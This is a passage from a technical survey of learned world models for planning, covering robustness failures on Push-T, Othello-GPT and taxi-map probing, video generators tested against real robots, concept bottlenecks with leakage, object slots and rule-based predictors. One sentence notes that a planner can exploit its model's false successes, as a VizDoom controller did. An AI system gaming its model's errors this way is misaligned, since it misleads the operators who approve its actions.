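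The result resembles the one with the robot arm. In both cases, the training data came from purposeful behaviour and covered only some of the situations the simulation allows. An expert rarely leaves the block in a corner facing the wrong way, so the model has little chance to learn how to get it out.

Nearly all the rates for changed scenes are low, but small differences between them could be chance. The rates are all multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from 50 trials. A rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so PLDM's 52% with a different agent shape is indistinguishable from its 50.8% with the original shape. LeWorldModel's fall from 50.8% to 6% when the canvas changes colour is much too large to be chance.

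Colour has no effect on how the block moves, so the models must have relied on something irrelevant. When the researchers tried many background colours with LeWorldModel, its success rate stayed high for colours near the original white and held up better for green, the colour of the target mark, than for most others. It collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model depends on particular contrasts between the objects and the background. Covering parts of the picture with small squares also harmed planning. All the models tolerated a few squares, but their success rates fell quickly with more.

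LeWorldModel's prediction error did not rise significantly when an object suddenly changed colour, but in the Push-T test, a different block colour reduced its success rate by more than half. The model may predict a recoloured scene about as accurately as before and still plan badly in it, so the first finding does not show that it ignores colour.

### Why prediction error gives little warning

A system could in principle compare its predictions with what it later observes and stop when the error becomes too large. Maes and colleagues tested whether this error separates successful plans from failed ones. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings: the expert recordings used in training, other expert recordings, random movements, and random movements with every property of the scene changed at once. The error rose from one setting to the next. But within each setting, successful and failed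 plans had about the same error, for both LeWorldModel and PLDM.

Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the error. That does not explain how an unfamiliar input can spoil a plan without noticeably increasing the error. Part of the answer may be that a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. Suppose two moves would leave the block 1 and 2 units from the goal. In the table, one model overestimates both distances by 3 units, and another makes much smaller errors.

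| | Distance after move A | Distance after move B | Average squared error | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 1 | 2 | – | A |
| First model | 4 | 5 | 9 | A |
| Second model | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.36 | B |

The first model has 25 times the squared error but leads to the right move. This can happen in many ways with a representation of 192 numbers, because even a small error in the block's angle may ruin the plan, but numbers that barely affect the ranking can be far off without harm.

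The error may still signal that conditions have changed, since its average rose as the scenes became less familiar. But a low error on a particular plan is poor evidence that the plan will work.

### Attempted repairs

One repair is to use object slots. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model with them and compares it with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. On Push-T, a good slot encoder puts the agent, the block and the goal into separate slots, while a poor one splits an object across several slots or mixes it with the background.

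Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the slot encoder at several stages of its training and built a world model on each version. Planning succeeded more often when the slots separated the objects better, with a correlation of 0.96 on Push-T, but the gains levelled off once the separation was good. The best slots gave a success rate of 84.7%, compared with 74.7% for an older slot encoder in the same setup. The older encoder reached a similar rate, 85.3%, only when the world model also received readings of the agent's own position and was trained to predict hidden slots from visible ones.

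When the objects' appearance changed, the slot model kept the highest success rates, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWorldModel's collapsed. On Push-T, a different background colour lowered success rates for all three models, and most for LeWorldModel. In a three-dimensional task with cubes, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates throughout, while LeWorldModel got worse when the whole scene changed.

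The slots probably explain only part of the robustness to changes in appearance. Both the slot model and DINO-WM use frozen encoders from the DINO family, which were pretrained on large collections of photographs, whereas LeWorldModel's encoder was trained only on recordings of the task. An encoder trained on objects in many colours is more likely to represent a red and a blue block similarly. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore regard the pretrained features as the main source of the robustness.

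The stable-worldmodel results partly fit this explanation. Changing the colour of the agent or the block lowered DINO-WM's success rate only from 20% to 18%. But the rate was already low before the colour change, so familiar-looking features were evidently not enough when the situations were unfamiliar.

All three models failed when the block changed shape, and only PLDM succeeded when the agent changed shape. Unlike a change of colour, a change in the block's shape alters how it slides and turns when the agent pushes it. Even a perfect encoder would then pass the right state to a predictor that has learned the wrong physics.

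Another option is to train the encoder to keep whatever the system's actions affect, by having a second network predict from two successive representations which action came between them. Klindt and colleagues consider this a promising way to avoid collapse without requiring a Gaussian distribution. However, it does not prevent failures when appearance changes. PLDM's loss already includes a term for this prediction, and its success rate fell to 8% when the agent changed colour.

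A bisimulation encoder goes further and learns to give two observations similar representations if the same actions lead to the same rewards and equivalent next states from both. The planner should then receive similar representations of a scene with a red canvas and the same scene with a white one. But if every canvas in the training data is white, the encoder has no examples showing that the colour makes no difference.

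Wider training data would address this more directly. The stable-worldmodel platform can vary colours, sizes, lighting and friction while it collects recordings, although the models in the Push-T tests were not trained on such variations. Engineers still have to think of the right variations beforehand, because varying the colours will not prepare a model for a new shape.

A system can also keep learning from the results of its own actions, and this can make a large difference. Trained on recorded data, TD-MPC2 reached only 12% on Push-T. A plot of its internal states shows that its chosen actions soon led it away from anything in the expert recordings. When it could try out its actions and train on the results, it did about as well as or better than an established reinforcement learning method on nine simulated control tasks.

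Those tasks were different and had rewards, so the results don't show that LeWorldModel would recover on a red canvas if it kept learning. Outside a simulator, a system that learns this way may also have to make a bad move before it can learn to predict the consequences.

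## World models inside language models and video generators

Engineers designed LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as world models. A rival view is that a large enough predictor of text or video will form a world model without a special design, because a network can only predict text or video really well if it represents the things they are about. There is good evidence that something like this happens, but much less evidence that the resulting models are reliable enough to base decisions on.

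### The board inside Othello-GPT

The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and each move turns over the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4 and H6. The training data did not include the rules or any picture of a board.

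The trained model's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not computing the board from the moves by itself.

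To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board. The model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, which shows that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

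The linear probes had failed because they were trained to decode the wrong variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t gives this product. A variable that people find obvious can therefore be hard to decode even when a closely related one is easy to decode.

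In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. The models learned similar features of the board, and the researchers could link these to the actual board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

An error rate of 1.7% per square still means an average of about one wrong square per 64-square board, and one wrong disc can change which moves are legal. The errors may come from the probe rather than the model, so a better test would examine the model's predictions over many moves.

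In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised such tests. In their main example, they trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The turns the models predicted were possible nearly 100% of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route between two places. Their internal states also seemed to encode the taxi's location.

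However, the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions looked little like Manhattan. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect 4 to explain why checking one turn at a time had missed all this. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

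Their own tests compare longer continuations. Two routes to the same corner should allow exactly the same onward journeys, while routes to different corners should differ in at least one, even if both corners allow a left turn. Language models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also did well on some tasks but fell far short of the true model on these tests.

Planetary orbits show another way to predict well without the right model. Suppose a planet moves around a star in a circle, covering 60 degrees between observations. Its position x along one axis then follows the rule

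xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

From 1 and 0.5, the rule correctly gives −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. But it contains neither a mass nor a force, so it can't predict how the orbit would change if the star were twice as heavy. Planning requires answering questions like this, because an action changes the conditions.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study by Vafa and others, tested whether a language model trained on orbits had learned more than such a rule. The researchers gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have extrapolated from this data to the correct forces. This one predicted orbits very accurately, but the formula that best described the forces it predicted made no physical sense. Models that did better on this type of test were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the same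 underlying world.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the forces failed to emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. The paper looks for the cause in inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network's design and training.

These were small models, each trained on a narrow kind of data, and today's large language models may do better. They are also harder to test, since no one has a complete map of the world their training text describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model normally completed it with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This shows that the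 model looked up an intermediate fact and used it, much as Othello-GPT used its board, but not that its many facts about geography fit together into one coherent map.

### When an agent must contain a world model

A theorem by Richens and colleagues, published in *General agents contain world models* (2025), approaches the question from the other side. It states that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, and that anyone who can set it goals can recover this model from its choices. The environment must meet these conditions:

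- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results stay the same over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

For every goal that takes up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must also be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a fixed number below 1. The researchers can then estimate the probability of every result of every action. For a given δ, the largest possible error in these estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

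The method is like asking someone to bet. Suppose a robot pulls at a sticky drawer that opens 70% of the time. The researchers give it a goal that it can meet by betting either that the drawer will open at most k times in ten pulls or that it will open more than k times, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. At k = 6 the better bet is "more than k", which wins 65% of the time, but at k = 7 it is "at most k", which wins 62% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches bets at k = 7, and from that switch the researchers can infer that the drawer's chance of opening is about 7 in 10.

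The theorem also implies that a system must fail at some multi-step goals if its predictions describe an impossible street map, as the taxi models' did, and the detours were multi-step goals. The theorem does not imply such failures for an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead.

This partly supports the rival view, since a sufficiently capable agent has a world model whether or not anyone designed one. But the theorem doesn't limit how the agent stores the model. It may be tacit, like the arithmetic in a calculator's circuits, with no separate component that holds it and no variable that a simple probe can read. Recovering the model from behaviour is also slow. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, and a robot's camera can record far more than 1,000 different images. The theorem's conditions are also unrealistic for most robots, because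 a camera doesn't show everything and some changes, such as breaking a jug, can't be undone.

So the theorem gives no reason to expect that an engineer could extract the world model from a language model and use it in a planner, or check it before a decision.

### What video and scene generators predict

Video generators make their predictions visible, which neither Othello-GPT nor a JEPA does by default. These generators differ in how usable they would be for planning.

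| System | What it produces | Actions it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | The next frames of a game in compressed form, and rewards | Mouse and keyboard |
| Genie 3 | The next frames of an interactive scene | Movement, and text that triggers events |
| Cosmos 3 | Video of physical scenes | Robot actions, among other inputs |
| Marble | A three-dimensional scene | None that change the scene over time |

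Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, comes closest to the old idea of training in a dream. Its policy learned to play Minecraft entirely inside the model's predictions, from recordings of people playing. It then collected diamonds in the real game, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it rarely succeeded.

Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, turns a text description into a scene that a user can walk through in real time and that stays consistent for a few minutes. Wang and colleagues note that companies have described some industrial models, including Genie 3, in technical reports or blog posts, not formal papers. Cosmos is Nvidia's family of models for robots and vehicles. A robot could use a scene from World Labs' Marble to work out what is behind a wall, but not to predict what would happen if it pushed a cup.

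LeCun objects that such models waste effort on unpredictable pixels. Wang and colleagues argue instead that a generator learns which pictures tend to follow which and draws a likely continuation, without calculating how objects move. If most of the grasps in its training videos succeed, it is likely to show a successful grasp even when the gripper is slightly too far to the left.

### Two ways to test for physical knowledge

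Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether generators or JEPAs model physics better. Both used pairs of short videos. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side in one video but never reappears in the other.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should be impossible. The researchers used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. They gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video and had it predict the representation of the following frames. They then measured how far this prediction was from the representation of the actual frames, a distance they called surprise. V-JEPA passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible video. It received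 no training on the task.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, language models that accept video, did about as poorly, though they had to be asked directly which video was impossible. V-JEPA was good at noticing that an object had vanished, but a version of it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other, which is a serious gap for a robot that has to push things. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of initial frames that gave each model its best result for each kind of event.

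Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested three video diffusion models. They ran each model's denoising process in reverse, from an existing video back to noise, and recorded the network's activations along the way. Then they trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible from impossible events, using 60% of the test videos for training and the rest for testing. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2.

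The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Surprise shows what the model's own predictor expects, while a probe shows only what someone with labelled examples can read from the model's activations. Esmati and colleagues also found that a network can contain a signal of physical plausibility and still generate videos that break the laws of physics.

Most of the difference between V-JEPA's 98% and V-JEPA 2's 71% probably comes from the task. Garrido and colleagues compared two videos of the same scene, while the headline figures of Esmati and colleagues come from judging each video alone, which is harder. For example, a model's surprise might be 2 for the possible video and 3 for the impossible one in a simple scene, and 5 and 6 in a busy scene. Picking the more surprising video in each scene finds the impossible one both times, but a single cut-off for all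 four videos sorts at most three correctly. The 71% is also an average over two tests and over all the network's layers, including early ones that contain little information about physics.

The diffusion models still matched or beat V-JEPA 2 when Esmati and colleagues tested probes on pairs. But their lead is not robust. On IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%, and neither type was clearly ahead. For WAN-1.3B, cutting the reverse process from 100 steps to 20 also lowered the probes' accuracy from 82% to 57%, even though the reconstructed video still looked good.

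The type of probe matters at least as much. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared simple linear probes with attentive probes, small networks that can follow how the representation changes during a video. The table shows the best results for four models, of which only LTX-Video is a diffusion model. A model passed a scene on IntPhys 2 only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. On MVP, a test that uses pairs of more natural videos, the model had to get both videos in a pair right, which happens by chance one time in four.

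| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

LTX-Video matches or slightly beats the best of the other models with linear probes, but comes last on both tests with attentive probes. The attentive-probe results matter more for a planner, because its predictor is a large network and can use patterns that a linear probe misses. For an engineer who wants to set a simple limit on a variable, the linear-probe results matter more, because the variable needs to be easy to read. Neither study shows whether predicting pixels or predicting representations is the better way to learn physics.

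### Predictions compared with real robots

For decisions, it matters more whether the model correctly predicts what a particular action will do. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Nvidia, the robot maker AgiBot and several universities, tested this directly. They recorded robots and people picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, including many failed attempts. They then gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, and compared the video it generated with what had happened.

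In one example, the real gripper closes beside the fruit and comes up without it, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit. Nothing in the generated video looks wrong. The researchers had adapted the models to AgiBot's robot with recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or went poorly, so their training data included failures.

The models reproduced the robot's movements much better than the effects of those movements. In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot recordings, Cosmos 3 had a similarity score of 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot's arm but 45.4 for the position of the object it was handling. The gap appeared in every model and with every robot. This makes sense because the recorded actions determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's movement depends on contact, friction and weight.

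Predictions also got worse over time. The table shows scores for the first 30 seconds and for whole recordings of about two minutes. "Outcome" is how often the generated video showed the right result of an attempt, such as a closed drawer. "Position" is the average of the scores for the arm and the object.

| Model | Outcome, 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Position, 30 seconds | Position, whole recording |
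|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

GE-Sim 2.0 may have done best because it receives the planned movements as marks on the image. Its training on an earlier AgiBot robot may also have helped, since its lead shrank on a robot of a different make. Even this model often showed the wrong outcome. A video can score well on position and still show the wrong outcome. In one generated video, the arm's movements were close to the real ones, but a drawer that the real robot had closed remained open.

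Video predictions have the advantage that people can watch them. An operator who sees in the predicted video that a robot arm will sweep a glass off the table can stop the arm, without labelled variables or a probe. An operator could not use a list of 192 numbers from LeWorldModel this way unless someone trained a decoder for it. But the fact that people can watch a video does not make it explicit in any of the four senses used here. The viewer has to recognise the glass and judge whether it will fall, and the video contains no variable for the glass or its fall that a planner could check.

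A viewer also can't easily catch the most dangerous mistakes, in which the model shows success for an attempt that will fail. Suppose a robot will succeed in 60 of 100 attempts, and the model shows success for 55 of those 60 and for 20 of the 40 failures. The operator sees 75 successes, more than a quarter of which are false. If the videos look equally realistic, watching them more carefully won't help. A planner can also exploit these false successes, as the VizDoom controller did with its model's mistakes.

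In a test of WorldOracle's scoring, 119 people compared pairs of generated videos, and their preferences agreed with the scores about 90% of the time. But the participants could see the real recording next to the generated ones, which an operator who has to approve an action beforehand can't do.

Developers can choose a model for judging robot policies by how consistently it follows the robot's actions over long periods. *GigaWorld-1* compared over 324,000 simulated robot runs with real ones and found that a model's usefulness for this purpose depends mainly on that consistency, not on how realistic the video looks at first. Such tests show how often a model's predictions are wrong, but an operator still needs a separate check on any single prediction, such as a gripper sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding anything.

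## World models built from named concepts, objects and programs

Researchers can find out what a JEPA or a video generator represents only after training, with probes and edits. Engineers can instead build a model from parts people can read, such as labelled concepts, a slot for each object, or rules in logic or code. This makes some errors much easier to find, but someone has to supply the labels or rules, and the system has to identify the right objects in the camera image.

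### Decisions that pass through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output in two stages:

ĉ = h(x)

ŷ = q(ĉ)

The concept predictor h turns an input x, such as an image, into scores ĉ for concepts that people have chosen and labelled. A second function, q, computes the output ŷ from these scores alone. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) justifies this design on the grounds that the concepts should explain the output well, since all the information that reaches the output passes through them.

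Suppose a car sets its speed, in km/h, from the scores for "person on the road" and "wet road":

speed = 50 − 40 × person − 10 × wet

On a rainy evening the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so the car chooses 50 − 4 − 9 = 37 km/h. A test engineer looks at the picture, sees a man in a dark coat on the road and changes the first score to 1, which lowers the speed to 1 km/h. The engineer now knows that the car's rule for slowing down works and that its detection of people needs fixing.

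In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the design on bird photographs and knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the model scored ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and used them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. On both tasks, the design was about as accurate as standard networks, and its accuracy rose significantly when people corrected its mistakes about concepts. Its concept scores also had smaller errors than those from linear probes on a standard network, so training on concept labels made the concepts easier to read.

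Correcting one score does not change the others. If the model has missed the bone spurs, it may also have underestimated how far the joint has narrowed, and a doctor then has to correct both. Later versions of the design estimate how concepts vary together, so correcting one score also adjusts the others.

In agents, q is a policy that chooses actions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives "Paddle Location > 0?" as an example of a concept for a video game. Developers usually pick a list of such concepts, train a policy that takes only those as input, measure how well it plays and revise the list. They can't try every list, because 20 candidate concepts allow over a million lists.

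Another approach lets the network form its own concepts, which researchers then try to name. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a team of agents learned a combat game this way. One concept seemed to track a particular enemy. Its score rose when the enemy came near, fell as it moved away, and dropped and stayed low after it died. The agents relied on some of their concepts. They normally won every game, but when the researchers fixed the score of any one of three other concepts at 0, the agents won at most one game in ten. However, a name based on watching a game is only a hypothesis about what the concept means.

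In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) added concepts to the generative world model DreamerV3 as labelled symbols. A person can then set a new task by writing a logical condition on the symbols, such as "the drawer is open and the cup is inside". But the symbols reliably get their intended meanings only if the training data include labels for them. If the labels cover only some of the possible states, the model generalises less well to tasks that involve the unlabelled states.

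### Leakage

A concept's score can be accurate and still carry information beyond what its label covers, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model for telling men from women in photographs that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

The same could happen in the car. Suppose it must also stop at red lights, but nobody has included a concept for them. Training lowers the error of the final decision, so h and q can learn to encode the light in the score for "wet". On a wet road, the score is 0.91 when the light is red and 0.90 when it isn't. On a dry road, it is 0.11 when the light is red and 0.10 when it isn't. Every score still rounds to the correct value for "wet". But an engineer who changes 0.91 to 1 because the road is obviously wet may erase the only information about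 the red light.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the correct output. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. If half of the lights are red, whatever the weather, the true value of "wet" gives 0 bits about whether to stop at the light, while the score gives 1 bit. Similarly, leakage between concepts occurs when the score for one concept gives more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

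Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. One way to detect it is to train two simple classifiers to predict the output, one from the true concepts and one from the model's scores. If the first reaches an accuracy of 0.60 and the second 0.75, the scores must contain information about the output that the true concepts don't. The result depends on the classifier, though. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was. They tested it mainly on synthetic data.

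A low leakage value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, meaning how much more their concept scores reveal about the output than the true concepts do. The original bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052, and a probabilistic version had the most, 0.108. A design called ECBM had only 0.002, but only because it predicts the output from the image instead of from the concepts. Other designs let q read unlabelled features alongside the concepts, which also keeps leakage low by letting information bypass the concepts.

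Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design never enforced a bottleneck, because training a score to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things. They penalize any information in a score beyond what its concept requires. In the car example, such a penalty would remove the hidden code, and the car could no longer stop at red lights unless someone added a concept for them. Leakage is therefore often a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete.

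### What makes a slot correspond to an object

Object-centred models divide the representation into slots, each meant to hold one object, and don't need a list of concepts. The slot model of Nazirjonov and colleagues uses slot attention, which divides each image patch among the slots according to similarity. With two slots, if a patch's similarity is 2 to slot 1 and 0 to slot 2, slot 1 gets a share of e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%, and slot 2 gets 12%. The method then recomputes each slot's numbers from its shares of the patches and divides the patches again. After a few rounds, patches with similar features tend to end up in the same slot.

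This procedure includes no definition of an object. Training makes the slots together reproduce the features of the whole image, and when there are only a few slots, they do this better if each one covers a region whose parts belong together. For video, an extra training term makes each slot resemble itself in the next frame more than it resembles the other slots. Without this term, the block could be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 3 in the next, and the predictor would have to match slots across frames.

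The regions can still be wrong. A block with a bright side and a dark side may take up two slots, and a grey block on a grey table may share a slot with part of the table. Researchers measure these errors by comparing each slot's region with the object's true outline. If a slot covers 80 of a block's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of the table, the region and the outline share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 67%. Nazirjonov and colleagues warn that such scores are less informative when the objects that matter for the task are small. A slot encoder could score well by separating the table, the wall and the robot, yet miss a screw that the task depends on.

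Good slots help with planning, as the Push-T experiments showed, but they are only partly readable. A person can see which region of the image belongs to slot 2, but the numbers inside the slot have no labels, so finding the object's speed requires a probe.

Matoses Gimenez and colleagues tried a code that people can read more directly. For each skill in their block-stacking task, the code records which object moves, where it goes and its rough position there, so a person can read an entry as "block 4 onto block 2". The method learns the code from scenes before and after the skill, without action labels, but it requires a list of objects with stable identities as input. It succeeded in 92% of the one-skill tasks with exact block positions from the simulator, and in 80% with positions estimated from camera images.

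### Rules and programs that predict the next state

A model can also replace the learned predictor with rules. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and a closed door blocks its way until it has stood on a button. A programmer might write this transition rule:

```
1  target = agent + move
2  blocked = target in walls
3  new_agent = agent if blocked else target
4  new_door = None if agent == button else door
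5  return new_agent, new_door
```

The agent is in cell 6, the closed door is in cell 7, the button is in cell 3, and the walls are in cells 0 and 12. For a move of +1, the program predicts that the agent will be in cell 7, but in a recording of the real game, the agent stays in cell 6.

To find the error, a person can work through the lines with these numbers. Line 1 gives a target of 7, which is correct. Line 2 sets `blocked` to false because 7 is not a wall, so the mistake is in this line. Changing it to `blocked = target in walls or target == door` fixes the mistake for every door in every corridor. A careful reader could have found the mistake without the recording, because the door appears only in lines 4 and 5 and so has no effect on how the agent moves. If a neural predictor made the same mistake, its developers would have to collect more recordings of closed doors, train it again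 and test whether the error was gone.

A language model can write such programs. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, has one write a program that describes how the world changes, while WorldCoder interacts with that world. The later PoE-World uses many small programs that each describe one regularity, and multiplies their predicted probabilities. It can then give a wrong program a low weight without changing the others. But Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, point out that models like WorldCoder take symbols as input and produce symbols as output. Something else therefore has to turn a camera image into symbols such as "agent in cell 6".

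Andreoni and colleagues trained a network to do this step for two simple games on a grid. For every cell, the network scores how true it is that the cell contains the agent, a wall, lava and so on. The predictor applies rules that the researchers wrote, so it has nothing to learn. The training data doesn't label individual cells. In the more complex game, each recording has only three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened.

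The network can learn from so little because the logic works with degrees of truth. Suppose a recording has three frames, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "the agent is at the goal". The score for "the agent reaches the goal at some point" is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

If the label is "yes", training raises this number, and it raises the third frame's score the most. Other rules restrict the answer further, for example by requiring exactly one agent.

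Without precautions, the network can also satisfy many of the rules about agents without detecting any. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall or the door on its right. A network that never detects an agent satisfies this rule because the "if" part is never met. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by not letting training adjust the scores in the "if" part of such a rule. When they left out this precaution, the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false detections, fell from 1.00 to 0.25 in the more complex game.

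With the precaution, the predictions stayed accurate for much longer than those of LeWorldModel. After 40 predicted steps, the F1 score for the agent and the door was 1.00 with 3,200 training recordings and 0.98 with 50. A probe on an adapted LeWorldModel scored 0.86 and 0.57, respectively. The table shows how often each system reached its goal.

| Task | Concepts and rules | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
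| Sliding puzzle, up to 20 moves allowed | 100% | 69.1% |
| Sliding puzzle, only the minimum number of moves allowed | 100% | 3.6% |
| Two rooms, with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |

LeWorldModel had some advantages, such as a reward signal for every frame and the chance to plan again after every five actions. But the rule-based model started with a complete and correct description of the game. The benefit is clearest in the last row, where a door opens and closes by itself. Neither system had trained with such a door. The researchers replaced the rule-based model's rules for the door and the agent's movement and kept its trained network, but they gave LeWorldModel no information about the change. The comparison therefore shows how valuable correct rules are, but provides little evidence about what to do when nobody knows them. The games were also deterministic and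 fully visible, unlike a real kitchen.

Rules can support a learned predictor instead of replacing it. In the block-stacking experiments of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, hand-written rules listed the skills that were possible in each situation, and a JEPA predicted their results. Removing the rules lowered the success rate on the shorter tasks by 10 to 47 percentage points. The JEPA was needed to choose among the possible skills. A planner that used the rules but chose at random never reached the goal.

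Two other projects put symbols inside a JEPA. *Knowledge, Rules and Their Embeddings* (Huang and Raza, 2026) trains a JEPA on rules as well as data. For a rule such as "if age > 50 and cholesterol > 200, then risk is high", training assigns low energy to the condition paired with its correct conclusion and high energy to wrong pairings. The paper reports 100% "logical accuracy" in a simulation and a clinical example. This score measures agreement with the rules, which can themselves come from the data, so a misleading pattern in the data could become a rule. The rules also shape the representation but don't name the individual numbers in it.

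The small robot controller in *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) can choose only from a fixed list of named skills, such as "grasp". A JEPA predicts what the chosen skill will lead to, and another network produces the movements. The controller succeeded in 40.0% of 200 trials on LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks. With the same symbolic part but one camera instead of two, it succeeded in only 10.5%, so its performance depended heavily on what the robot could see. The names cover only part of the decision, because the controller counts a subgoal as reached when two lists of unnamed numbers are close enough.

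### Whether readability cost accuracy

In the original concept bottlenecks, making the model readable reduced its performance little or not at all. *Prism* (2026) similarly reports that adding a bottleneck of 64 numbered concepts to a Go-playing agent did not measurably weaken its play. But the agent won every game against GnuGo, an older program, and an agent can win every game against a weak opponent even after losing some strength. The concepts also have no names, so the experiment doesn't show how restricting the agent to concepts people already have would affect its play.

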